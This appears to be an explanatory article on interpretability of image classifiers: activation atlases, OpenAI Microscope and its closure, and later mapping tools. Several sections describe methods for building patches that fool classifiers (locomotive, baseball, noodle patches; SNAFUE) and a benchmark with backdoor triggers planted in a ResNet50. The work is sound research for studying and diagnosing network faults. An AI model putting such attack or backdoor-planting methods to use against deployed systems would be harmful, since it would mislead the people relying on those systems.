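Carter and colleagues begin describing layer 4c at the top left of the atlas, with animal heads. The pictures show eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many species of mammal. Different types of fur and the backs of four-legged animals appear further down, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, and then ground without animals. The labels there include "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant". Sand and rocks give way to beaches, lakes and oceans.

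In the watery region, many labels name animals that don't appear in the pictures, such as "starfish" and "sea lion". This suggests that the network treats water as evidence for animals that live in it. Lakes and oceans are not clearly separate at this stage, and "hippopotamus" appears near "stingray".

The other side of the atlas has many kinds of text, which would help to identify a menu or a book jacket. People appear above the text. Very few of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are for people, but many of its photographs include them, and the network has learned to represent them, which a list of its classes would not show. The labels in this region name things people use, wear or do, including "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". Skin colour varies little in these pictures, which the authors suspect reflects the training photographs. Round food lies between the people and the animal heads. It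 is arranged mostly by colour and has labels such as "lemon" and "fig".

The authors also trace paths across the atlas. One leads from a single person to a crowd, another from water over a beach to rocky cliffs. Along a path in the plant region, the foliage becomes steadily blurrier. They speculate that the network could use blur to estimate an animal's size, because close-up photographs of insects usually have blurrier backgrounds than photographs of monkeys. But they drew these paths on the finished map and did not know how the paths ran through the full space. A smooth path on the map could jump between distant parts of that space, so the atlas doesn't establish that the network has a scale for blur or crowd size.

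### How the atlas changes from layer to layer

Carter and colleagues compared layers by looking at the parts of three atlases that contribute to the class "cabbage". Layer 3b has mostly textures and simple patterns. Layer 4c has recognizable things that many classes share, such as leaves, and the pictures in 5b correspond more closely to the classes. Similarly, text and pattern detectors are already present in 4b, and 5a seems to use them to tell menus from crossword puzzles and rulers. Fabrics with similar textures lie together in early layers, while later layers have specific types of clothing.

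Regions also appear to separate in later layers. The atlas of layer 4a has a vague area of mammals. By 4b, animals and people are in separate areas, with some fruit and other food between them. In 4c, the regions form small "peninsulas", which become more specialized in 4d and 4e.

The shapes of these regions are weaker evidence than the pictures. Each layer is laid out separately, so positions in different atlases don't correspond, and similar features turn up in unrelated places. A sharper peninsula may reflect a sharper distinction in the network, or UMAP may just have arranged the points differently. Rathore and colleagues provide some support that doesn't depend on a two-dimensional layout. They applied mapper to ResNet-18, another image classifier, and found a clear split between horses and deer only in its last layer.

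Newer vision models show a similar progression, though not all to the same degree. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly combine information from all of them. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) summarizes the result as a progression from units for edges and colours to units for parts of objects and categories. *From Colors to Classes* also reports that DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, already responds to complex images in its middle layers. MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of images, still has units for simple textures in its last layer.

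The clearest example of features combining in InceptionV1 is the class "sandbar". In layer 4c, sand and water appear in separate pictures, both with strong attributions to "sandbar". In layer 5b, a single picture contains both. Carter and colleagues interpret this as a new concept formed from two old ones. This is plausible, partly because a position in 5b draws on a larger area of the photograph and can cover the sand and water together. But averaging could produce the same picture from a cell that contained some vectors for sand and others for water. To tell which happened, a reader would need to look at the individual vectors in the cell.

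### Atlases for a single class

A full atlas shows too much at once for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes, say, a fireboat. One solution is to make each picture more transparent the less it contributes to "fireboat". In layer 4d, this leaves groups of pictures that show windows, cranes and water, which look like components of the class. The windows support "fireboat" strongly, but they support "streetcar" even more. The surroundings help to tell the two classes apart, since fireboats have water behind them and streetcars have buildings. These examples were chosen for brevity, so they illustrate how the display works but not how often a class divides so neatly into components.

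The display shows windows, cranes and water, but not how the later layers combine them. Because an atlas contains only precomputed averages, a reader also can't use it to work out what a new combination would look like. Carter and colleagues suggest that matrix factorization might recover some of this structure, but they did not know how to do it.

A class activation atlas removes irrelevant activations completely and arranges the remaining ones from scratch. The team generally got better results from t-SNE than from UMAP here, perhaps because a single class provides much sparser data. They filtered the activations in two ways:

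| Filter | Activations it keeps | What it can miss or include |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attribution | Those that support the chosen class more than any other class | Misses features that help the class but support another class more; includes weak background features |
| Magnitude | Those with a large attribution to the chosen class, even if they support another class more | Misses weak features that point mainly to the class; includes features shared with other classes |

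For "snorkel", the first filter leaves pictures of the ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. It can exclude fish, because a fish usually supports some fish class more than "snorkel". But fish often appear in photographs of snorkellers, and the network may use them as evidence. Suppose a fish activation contributes 3 to a fish class and 2 to "snorkel", while another activation contributes 0.2 to "snorkel" and less to every other class. The first filter keeps only the weaker activation, whereas a magnitude filter with a threshold of 1 keeps only the fish activation.

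The magnitude filter is therefore more useful for finding associations a person might not expect. Carter and colleagues used it to compare pairs of similar classes in one display. They placed each activation horizontally according to the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE only to group similar activations vertically. The horizontal axis has a definite meaning, unlike the axes of an ordinary atlas.

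In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side shows clear tubes and bird-like creatures. The scuba diver side shows shark-like creatures and a round, shiny metal object with a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". The authors concluded that the network uses a locomotive detector to recognize a diver's air tank. Similar comparisons led them to the baseball and noodle patches they used to try to fool the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents finding such problems as a main purpose of the technique. It mentions features reused between two classes and spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to accompany a class in the training photographs without being part of it.

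### Later maps of vision models

Carter and colleagues considered their atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve models, partly because atlases of even slightly different models are hard to compare. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues addressed this in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) by placing the units of different networks in a common space. For each unit, they collected the parts of photographs that activate it most, used a version of CLIP to turn each part into a vector that represents its content, and averaged the vectors. About 30 examples per unit were enough for a stable average. Units that respond to similar things have similar vectors, whichever layer or network they come from.

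Their UMAP map of the last hidden layer of the classifier ResNet50v2 has animals on the left and transport in the centre. Because CLIP also turns text into vectors, the program can label the units automatically, and a user can search for them by typing a word. More than a hundred units matched "dog". A comparison with an older, less extensively trained ResNet50 showed that the older model used the same mop-like feature to recognize mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat, while ResNet50v2 had a separate feature for the dog. This difference could be easy to miss in two separate atlases.

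The common space reflects what CLIP treats as similar, so it cannot show when a model uses similar features differently. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish have similar meanings, but a model that distinguishes the two animals may use them very differently. The map's entries are also single units, so it doesn't show common combinations of activations as an atlas does.

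Another way to compare vision models is to train one set of concepts for several of them at once, as *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does. Some concepts were active almost exclusively in DINOv2, including ones related to perspective, depth and the tilt of an image.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DinoVision, a much larger map of DINOv2. Each point is one of 32,000 concepts that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations. UMAP arranges the points on a plane, and their size shows how often each concept is active. Clicking on a point opens a heat map of where the concept responds in an image. The synthetic pictures start from photographs instead of noise. The map can also draw lines between concepts that are often active together, which restores some of the information about combinations that an activation atlas loses by averaging.

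The researchers coloured the map by how much each concept contributed to three tasks. Classification used concepts from all over the map, while outlining objects and estimating depth relied on more compact regions. The researchers warned that UMAP does not reliably preserve large-scale structure, so they also checked the pattern in the full space. There, the 100 most important concepts for each task pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen concepts. The conclusion that each task uses related concepts therefore doesn't depend on the map's layout.

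Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a check into the display in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, showing a UMAP map of a language model's features next to a graph. Each node in the graph is a ball of features that are close together in the full space, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters, but the graph showed several smaller ones. Two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the full space and shared a ball in the graph, but UMAP distorted their closeness.

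## Do patches suggested by the atlas fool the classifier?

When an atlas compares two similar classes, a reader can use a picture that seems out of place on one side to predict what will fool the classifier. If the network treats something that looks like a steam locomotive as evidence for "scuba diver", adding a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller should make the network more likely to answer "scuba diver". Carter and colleagues tested three such predictions by pasting ordinary pictures into ImageNet photographs.

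### From the atlas to a patch

The network seems to recognize air tanks with a locomotive detector, so the team took a photograph labelled "snorkel", pasted in a picture of a steam locomotive, and enlarged it step by step. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, a news report that draws on an interview with Olah, "scuba diver" was still among the network's top five classes when the locomotive was nearly half the size of the photograph. (The report calls the photograph one of a scuba diver, but its ImageNet label was "snorkel".)

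The second case compares "grey whale" with "great white shark". The atlas for the shark contains the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball. In layer 5b, this part of the atlas supports many kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. Carter and colleagues concluded that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

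A calculation with invented numbers shows how patch size can have this effect. Suppose the whale photograph gives "grey whale" a logit of 6, "great white shark" 5 because of the water, and "baseball" 0. Suppose also that each unit of patch size adds 2 to the shark logit and 4 to the baseball logit. At size 1, the logits are 6, 7 and 4, so "great white shark" is highest. At size 3, they are 6, 11 and 12, so "baseball" is highest. The patch adds more to "baseball" at every size, but only a large patch adds enough to overcome the 5 that "great white shark" gets from the rest of the photograph.

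The third case compares "frying pan" with "wok". Most of the differences are sensible, since woks are rounder and deeper, but the wok side also shows something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara". Carter told VentureBeat that the team learned of this association from the atlas. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original class's score less than the patches in the other two cases did. Carter and colleagues think this makes sense because the noodles were closer to the centre of the comparison, where the difference in attribution between the two classes is smaller. This suggests that horizontal position in the display partly predicts the size of the effect, though three photographs are too few to establish it.

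The noodle error also seems to have a different cause. Locomotives and air tanks look alike to the network, and Carter and colleagues use the term "multi-use" feature for a detector that responds to both. Noodles don't look like a wok, but the team suspects that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI considered this case particularly interesting because spurious correlations like this resemble errors that people worry about in practice, such as bias. The two faults may need different remedies. More photographs of noodles in frying pans could weaken the association with woks, but a multi-use feature has to split into separate features. The SemanticLens comparison found a possible example of such a split, between mops and Komondors, in the more extensively trained of two classifiers.

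### The larger test

A single photograph could be a lucky choice, so the team also ran a larger test. For each comparison, they tried ten patches, including the one described above, on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the intended class in about two in five photographs. When the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each photograph, the rate rose to about one in two.

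Success rates varied widely from patch to patch. OpenAI reports that noodles in the corner fooled the network 45% of the time and some other attacks succeeded up to 93% of the time. Since the overall rate was at most about one in two, some patches must have worked much less often.

The overall rate is also higher partly because each photograph got four attempts, one per corner. If each corner had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 87% of photographs. The actual rate was only about 50%, which suggests that success depended more on the photograph and the patch than on the patch's position.

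A patch can also change the answer by hiding something, such as the snorkel itself. To check for this, Carter and colleagues compared each patch with a patch of random noise, which covers the same evidence without adding a recognizable object. This is a good control for hiding, but to test how much the atlas contributed, they would have needed to compare their patches with pictures chosen by people who hadn't seen it. Someone might well guess that noodles suggest a wok, but very few people would guess that a baseball changes the answer from whale to shark, so the baseball and the locomotive are better evidence that the atlas reveals something about the network.

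The photographs came from the training set, and the team tested only one model. Networks usually classify their training photographs more confidently than new ones, so the success rate on new photographs could be different. The team also chose the comparisons by hand. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and the article presents three of them. The team states that not every comparison reveals such a patch and that not every picture in the atlas has an effect. The figure of two in five therefore describes patches that a person had already selected as promising, and doesn't measure how often a search through the atlas succeeds.

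Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their patches fool the network far less reliably than adversarial patches, whose pixels a computer optimizes to raise the target class's score across many photographs and positions. They also acknowledge that a different approach would probably be better for finding ordinary pictures that fool a network. Their patches are still valuable because a person used a map of the network to predict how it would respond to an unusual combination of objects, and was often right. Using ten pictures for each comparison also makes it less likely that the effect came from an accidental detail of one picture.

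The test supports the predicted effect more strongly than the explanation for it. If the baseball works through a detector for stitching and teeth, disabling that detector should make the patch much less effective. Pasting in a baseball cannot show that this detector is responsible, because the picture also activates many other units.

### Attacks based on descriptions of units

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the atlas with written descriptions of single units. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a classifier trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each unit, a program searched for a logical formula that describes where the unit is most active, using a set of photographs in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours. One unit's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The program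 scores a formula by its overlap with the unit's activity:

overlap = area where both the formula and the unit apply ÷ area where at least one of them applies

Because this layer feeds directly into the class scores, the researchers could tell from the weights which units contribute most to a class. They looked for formulas that didn't fit the class and edited photographs accordingly. For example, a unit that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the classifier's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit supports "swimming hole" when it detects water that isn't blue, and colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

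Mu and Andreas also tried their edited photographs on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water fooled many of the models, which suggests they had all learned a bias in the training photographs. The igloo didn't have the same effect across models, so they attribute it to the particular network. The atlas team tested only InceptionV1, so it couldn't distinguish a bias in the training photographs from a quirk of the network. When Mu and Andreas varied the igloo's size and position, it worked fairly reliably unless it was very small. A similar edit that made the network label a street as a fire escape was less reliable. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such edits succeed in general.

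The same approach worked on a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. For one of its units, the word "nobody" in the second sentence counts as evidence of contradiction. The model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model labelled it a contradiction, although the first sentence doesn't rule it out.

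In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues generated descriptions of units in ordinary language. Their program takes the 15 image regions that activate a unit most and generates a phrase that fits them. To find units that might cause errors, the researchers looked for descriptions containing very different words. One unit in an ImageNet classifier responded to both animals and vehicles. The researchers pasted objects of these kinds into three photographs that contained neither, and the classifier's predictions changed to classes they considered unrelated to the pasted objects. In their main example, pasting in a military vehicle changed the prediction to "amphibian". This is less surprising than they suggest, because ImageNet's "amphibian" class is for amphibious vehicles, not for frogs and newts.

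Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the explanation, because the researchers removed units instead of adding objects. They trained a classifier on ten classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random class names in the corner, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. According to the program's descriptions, 300 of the 1,024 units examined responded to text. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, whereas removing units without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. Text detectors therefore caused some of the errors, although removing them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers used the misleading photographs to decide how many units to remove. Without those photographs,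 they would have removed eight and gained 3.1 points.

### Automating the search

All of these attacks required a person to notice something odd and think of a picture to paste. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated both steps with a method called SNAFUE. To make photographs of one class look like another to an ImageNet classifier, it works as follows:

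1. An image generator produces ten synthetic patches, optimized to change the answer to the target class wherever they appear in a photograph.
2. The program runs these patches and 265,457 ordinary pictures through the classifier and records their activation vectors in the last layer before the class scores.
3. It selects the 300 ordinary pictures whose vectors point in the most similar directions to those of the synthetic patches. It leaves out any picture for which the target is already among the classifier's top ten classes, so it can't simply paste in a shark to get the answer "shark".
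4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Trying every picture on every photograph would take more than 13 million runs of the classifier for each pair of classes. The selection in the third step reduces this to 15,000, and the activation vectors of the ordinary pictures can be reused for other pairs.

Casper and colleagues first repeated all nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, including the three from the atlas. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the ones people had found. It also found working patches that the earlier researchers had missed.

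The team then attacked each of the 1,000 classes with the five classes that the network confused it with most. SNAFUE selected ten patches for each pair. Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451, or 6.9%, succeeded on at least half of the photographs, after the researchers subtracted the share that the network assigned to the target without a patch. This correction matters for classes as similar as frying pans and woks. As a control, they cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class, and 10.4% of those passed the same test. The patches from SNAFUE worked less often, but they are more useful for finding faults, because they show something other than the target and a person wouldn't expect them to work.

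These figures can't be compared directly with the atlas's two in five. That was the average success rate of patches for three pairs chosen by a person, whereas 6.9% is the share of patches that reached a 50% success rate across thousands of pairs. The automated search works at a much larger scale, and it found hundreds of faults that are easy to describe. Patches showing cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and patches showing young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, as with the noodles. They attribute others to the network representing different things in similar ways, such as black and white birds and killer whales. A person still has to look at the selected patches and work out what they have in common.

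The method was much weaker when the two classes had little in common. The researchers tried to make the network classify photographs of ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object, such as fire engines and street signs. Only one of the 1,000 patches using ordinary pictures succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although 54% fooled the network at least once. The synthetic patches usually succeeded on more than half, so it was possible to make the network confuse these classes. The atlas cases also all involve similar classes, so their success rates probably wouldn't carry over to unrelated ones.

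### Tests with planted faults

With a real network, nobody has a complete list of its faults, so it's hard to know what a tool has missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting 12 faults in a ResNet50 classifier. They altered a small share of the training photographs so that the network would learn to give a wrong answer whenever a particular trigger appeared. There were three kinds of trigger:

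| Kind of trigger | Example | Wrong answer | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style of the whole photograph | Jaguar | Vizsla, a breed of dog | 98.1% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

Some faults depended on a combination, as in the atlas cases. For instance, a green star made the network output "orangutan" only when the star appeared in a photograph of a wallet.

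The researchers then used nine methods to generate pictures of what might trigger each wrong answer. The study had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the ten best pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. Participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

People using any single method found the right trigger no more than half the time overall. The best single methods were SNAFUE and two that generate synthetic patches. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but the improvement was not statistically significant. No method let people reliably identify the triggers that changed a photograph's style.

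Several of the methods were versions of feature visualization, so the results are also relevant to the pictures in the catalogues. Pictures made by adjusting the strengths of waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, were among the least helpful. Pictures of the wrong class's logit were among the most helpful when a small neural network generated them. The optimization method can therefore affect whether a person recognizes a fault. Pictures of the ten hidden units that most increased the wrong class's score were less helpful than pictures of its logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network detects a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of single units add irrelevant details.

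They also tested 16 attribution methods that produce heat maps. This task was easier because the photographs already contained the trigger. Even so, most of the methods did not reliably locate it better than a simple program that marks the edges in an image.

The benchmark includes only 12 faults, and participants had to pick the trigger from a list, which is easier than naming it unaided. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. The researchers caution that a poor score isn't necessarily strong evidence against a tool.

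They did not test activation atlases, but the way an atlas samples photographs suggests which faults it could reveal. The pasted triggers appeared in one training photograph in 3,000 and covered about 8% of its area, so an atlas made from a million of these photographs, with one activation vector from each, would have about 27 vectors from the trigger. Averaging the vectors in each cell could easily hide these, though an atlas restricted to "bullfrog" might still show the smiley. An atlas made only from clean photographs would have no such vectors. Forks, however, appear in ordinary photographs, so an atlas for "cicada" could reveal that fault even without the altered training set.

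## What did Microscope hold, how was it used, and what became of it?

An activation atlas can suggest that one detector responds to both the stitching on a baseball and the teeth of a shark, but it doesn't show which unit it is. Finding the unit means going through the layer's units one at a time, which OpenAI Microscope's unit pages made practical from April 2020. The site was gone by August 2025, apparently without an announcement from OpenAI.

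### From a network to a single unit

Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* quotes OpenAI comparing the site to a real microscope. A visitor chose a "location", the part of a network to look at, which was either a layer or a single unit, and a "technique", the lens to look through. Most techniques worked only for layers or only for units, so a visitor could get a feature visualization of a unit but not of its layer.

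KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020) shows how visitors browsed AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. They first saw a graph of the network, with a node for each layer and lines between connected layers. Selecting a node such as conv5_1, from the last of AlexNet's five convolutional stages, brought up pictures of the layer's units. Opening a unit showed its feature visualization next to the dataset examples that activated it most.

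These photographs are the ones that activate the trained unit most strongly. KDnuggets describes them as the ones that were relevant to the formation of the features, which is a common misreading. Finding the photographs that shaped the unit during training would require a different method, such as Koh and Liang's, which Building Blocks mentions as a hoped-for addition to its interfaces.

Microscope also had two techniques that the earlier catalogues of units lacked. One was DeepDream, a method that Google researchers published in 2015, which targets a whole layer. The computer changes an image to raise this score:

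score = sum of activation² over all units and positions in the layer

Squaring favours units that already respond strongly. Raising an activation from 10 to 11 adds 21 to the score, while raising one from 1 to 2 adds only 3. The optimization therefore exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to detect in the image. The resulting image suggests what kinds of pattern the layer responds to, but it mixes the patterns of many units, so it isn't good evidence about any one of them.

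The other was the synthetic tuning curve, which Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) traces to neuroscience. Neuroscientists show an animal a bar at many different angles and plot how strongly one neuron responds to each. Microscope did the same with units and computer-drawn test patterns. To test a curve detector, for example, a researcher can draw the same curve at every angle. The plot peaks at the angle that activates the unit most strongly, and the slope on either side shows how selective the unit is.

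A tuning curve includes weak responses, which a page of top photographs leaves out. It also separates the property being tested from everything that usually comes with it. For example, a curved line can be shown without the clock face that might surround it in a photograph. But someone has to choose the property in advance, and a reader would learn little about a unit that detects dog fur from a plot of its responses to curved lines.

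### The models

OpenAI's launch post puts the number of models at eight in its opening sentence and nine further down, with no list that would show which is correct. InfoQ (2020), Synced and The Next Web (2020) reported eight, while Analytics India Magazine and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) reported nine.

Together, these reports name four models: AlexNet, a second AlexNet trained on the Places collection of scene photographs, InceptionV1 and ResNet v2. The two AlexNets have much the same design but learned from different photographs, so a kind of unit that appears in both is unlikely to be a product of ImageNet's particular classes.

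VentureBeat put the collection at millions of images. OpenAI wrote of networks with thousands of neurons, or sometimes tens of thousands, whereas InfoQ gave hundreds of thousands for each model. InfoQ's figure makes sense if a detector counts as a separate neuron at every position where it is applied, since layer 4c of InceptionV1 alone produces 100,352 activations. Microscope had one page per detector, so OpenAI's figures are the better guide to its size.

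OpenAI planned to add other models and techniques within months. The only clearly documented addition was CLIP, around March 2021. Goh and colleagues worked mostly on one version, CLIP RN50x4, which OpenAI describes as a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scaled up four times. Unlike InceptionV1's units, some of this version's units respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words.

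### Why OpenAI built it

Anyone could already make these pictures, because the models and the Lucid library were public. OpenAI argued that doing so was tedious, and that Microscope cut the time to look at a unit from minutes to seconds. This matters most to researchers who don't yet know what to look for, because few people would wait minutes for each of 500 pictures in the hope of finding something odd. OpenAI credited this quick browsing with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, an unexpected family of units that respond where fine texture meets coarse or blurred texture.

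OpenAI gave every unit a permanent address so that claims about it would be easier to check. A link in an article took the reader straight to the unit and identified which version of InceptionV1 the writer meant. OpenAI thought this would especially help researchers at different institutions.

The remaining reason was computing time. Interpretability needs less computing power than most machine learning research, but illustrating whole networks can still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. If each picture takes half a minute, the 5,488 units in InceptionV1's nine modules would take about 46 hours, and eight networks of that size would take about 366. OpenAI made the pictures once so that others didn't have to, and encouraged people to reuse them. VentureBeat reported that they were available under a Creative Commons licence.

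Anyone could use the Microscope website, but OpenAI saw its main value in "persistent, shared artifacts" that would let researchers compare the same models over many years. OpenAI also hoped to attract people from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience.

Researchers used the links as intended. In one project on how CLIP builds its units out of earlier ones, readers could click any unit in a figure to open its Microscope page. Visitors who found something interesting could share it in a Slack channel run by *Distill*, the online journal that published most of this research, but the next visitor to the unit's page would not see the discussion there.

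Microscope was less useful to people who wanted to understand the technique itself. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a tutorial posted on a web forum, names Microscope as the obvious place to look at results. But the tutorial's writer wanted to reproduce the idea without relying on something "somewhat black box", and wrote a short program instead.

### The car detector

OpenAI's example of a car detector (4c:447) built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237) contains four claims, three about what the individual units detect and one about how they are connected.

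The pages could provide evidence for the first three. A reader could open 4b:373 and see whether its feature visualization looked like a wheel and whether its photographs showed wheels. If they showed dogs' faces instead, the reader could reject the whole claim within seconds.

Microscope couldn't show that the car detector is built from the wheel and window detectors. Cars have wheels and windows, so all three units would respond to many of the same photographs even if they weren't connected. The car detector could rely on headlights and paintwork, for instance, and its page might look the same.

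The missing evidence is in the weights, which Olah and colleagues had described in *Zoom In* a month before Microscope opened. Unit 4c:447 takes input from a five-by-five area of positions in layer 4b. Window detectors raise its activation when they respond near the top of this area and lower it when they respond near the bottom, while wheel detectors do the reverse. The weights also show input from a car-body detector, 4b:491, which OpenAI's one-sentence version omits.

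Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window detector has a weight of 0.4 at the top and −0.3 at the bottom, and the wheel detector has −0.2 at the top and 0.5 at the bottom. An upright car produces a window activation of 2 at the top and a wheel activation of 3 at the bottom. The sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, so the car detector responds. Turning the car upside down swaps the positions of the windows and wheels, so the sum is −0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = −1.2 and the unit outputs zero. An overturned car should therefore excite the unit much less. The photographs on the unit's page are a poor test of this prediction because hardly any photographs show a car on its roof.

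Even reading the weights takes some work, because no single stored weight links the wheel detector to the car detector. In the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, the network condenses the 512 units of 4b into 24 mixtures before it applies the five by five window. A researcher has to multiply the weights going into the mixtures by the weights coming out of them. The result is approximate because the network also replaces any negative mixture with zero.

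An experiment that set the wheel detector's activation to zero would give stronger evidence. If the car detector's response to ordinary photographs then fell, the car detector would depend on the wheel detector. Microscope offered only prepared pictures, so a visitor had to run the model elsewhere to do this. OpenAI said only that Microscope would let others explore the units and evaluate the claim, and it was well suited to that.

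### The closure and the broken links

OpenAI's launch post is still online, with links to the three units in the car example and no notice that the site has closed. No OpenAI statement about the closure has been found, so the reason is unknown and the date can only be narrowed to a range. The work on CLIP shows that OpenAI was still adding to Microscope around March 2021. Bocini (2025) wrote in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis dated 29 August 2025, that the original tool was unavailable and that this had created a critical gap in reproducibility. Microscope therefore closed sometime between those dates.

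Microscope lasted less than five and a half years. When it launched, David Ha, a research scientist at Google Brain, tweeted that it made him imagine people in the distant future looking back at deep learning in a computer history museum.

The closure did the most damage to the purpose OpenAI had valued most, which was to give researchers a lasting reference they could share. Articles that linked to a Microscope page instead of printing the picture no longer show readers that evidence. Readers can usually still tell which unit a claim is about, because a label such as "4c:447" identifies it if the writer also gave the version of the model. The dead links can also help, since their addresses contain the names of the model and layer and the unit's number.

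With that information, a researcher can recreate most of a page. The photographs should be the same if the researcher uses the same weights and the same set of images, because ranking them involves no chance. The feature visualization will be different, because the optimization starts from random noise. A new picture of a wheel detector should still look like wheels, but the researcher can't use it to check a remark about a detail of the original. Lucid also runs only on the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and Google replaced that version in 2019. Seeing what a page showed can now take an afternoon, compared with seconds in 2020.

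*Zoom In* depends less on Microscope than later articles do because it came out before Microscope. Its links for 4c:447 and 4b:237 lead to separate pages about the units' weights. *Distill*'s circuits project stored those pages with Google. A web archive could fill some of the other gaps, but only for pages that it saved with their pictures, and Microscope had millions of pictures. The licence would have allowed anyone to copy the collection while it was online, and a complete copy in a public repository would have kept it available after the closure.

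### What a reader can browse now

The *Distill* articles remain available, although the journal stopped publishing in 2021. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* still includes its explorable atlas, and the circuits articles include a guided tour of the units in InceptionV1's first five layers.

Volunteers have rebuilt parts of Microscope. Akanksha Devkar and Youngjin Shin have each made a site for InceptionV1. Shin's site, *Feature Visualization*, is named after the article whose method it reproduces. Bocini rebuilt the pages for one layer of CLIP while working at Harvard Medical School. The closest successor in scale is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin started in 2023 for language models.

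| Site | Models | What it shows for a unit | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V1 Microscope | InceptionV1, 5,804 units | One feature visualization and the ten photographs that excite the unit most, each with a crop of the relevant part | Devkar |
| *Feature Visualization* playground | InceptionV1, more than 1,500 units | Feature visualizations, with further options for whole layers and classes | Shin |
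| Rebuilt CLIP Microscope | CLIP RN50x4, the 2,560 units of one late layer | One feature visualization, up to 100 photographs, maps of where the unit responds, and statistics on its activations | Bocini |
| Neuronpedia | About 40 models, mostly versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen | The texts that activate it most, the output words it favours, how often it is active, and a live test on the visitor's own text | Lin, with outside funding and contributors |

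Devkar's site comes closest to the original for InceptionV1. It has 5,804 units, while the nine modules and three earlier convolutional layers in the 2014 paper add up to 5,808. The totals differ because the version that Lucid uses has 508 units in layer 4a instead of 512, which shows why OpenAI worried about versions of the model. Devkar warns visitors to treat the pictures as evidence about a unit, not as a definitive label for it.

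The CLIP rebuild restores the links as well as the pictures. Bocini's thesis links the name of each of the ten concepts it studies, from "fire" to "Arabic alphabet", to the page of the unit that responds to it. The photographs on these pages come from ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on captioned images from the internet. ImageNet's classes are mostly objects and animals, so it may have few good examples for a unit that responds to a politician or to Arabic writing. The photographs that activate such a unit most strongly could then be only the closest matches in ImageNet. For the thesis's experiments, Bocini collected separate images from the web, 30 for each concept by default.

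The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, which holds the pictures in this format, is easier to preserve because each photograph's filename gives its rank, how strongly it activated the unit, and its ImageNet number. Anyone with a copy of the folder could rebuild the pages without the website. But a volunteer's catalogue can be fragile in other ways. The dataset's instructions still have a placeholder for the owner's username, and Bocini's thesis already uses two different web addresses for the tool.

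None of these sites replaces Microscope as a place to compare vision models. Two cover only InceptionV1, and the third covers only one layer of CLIP. They don't include AlexNet or ResNet v2, so a reader who wants to check whether an InceptionV1 detector has counterparts in those networks now has to generate the pictures. The descriptions of the rebuilt pages also don't mention tuning curves, the only part of a Microscope page that showed how a unit's response changes with a single property.

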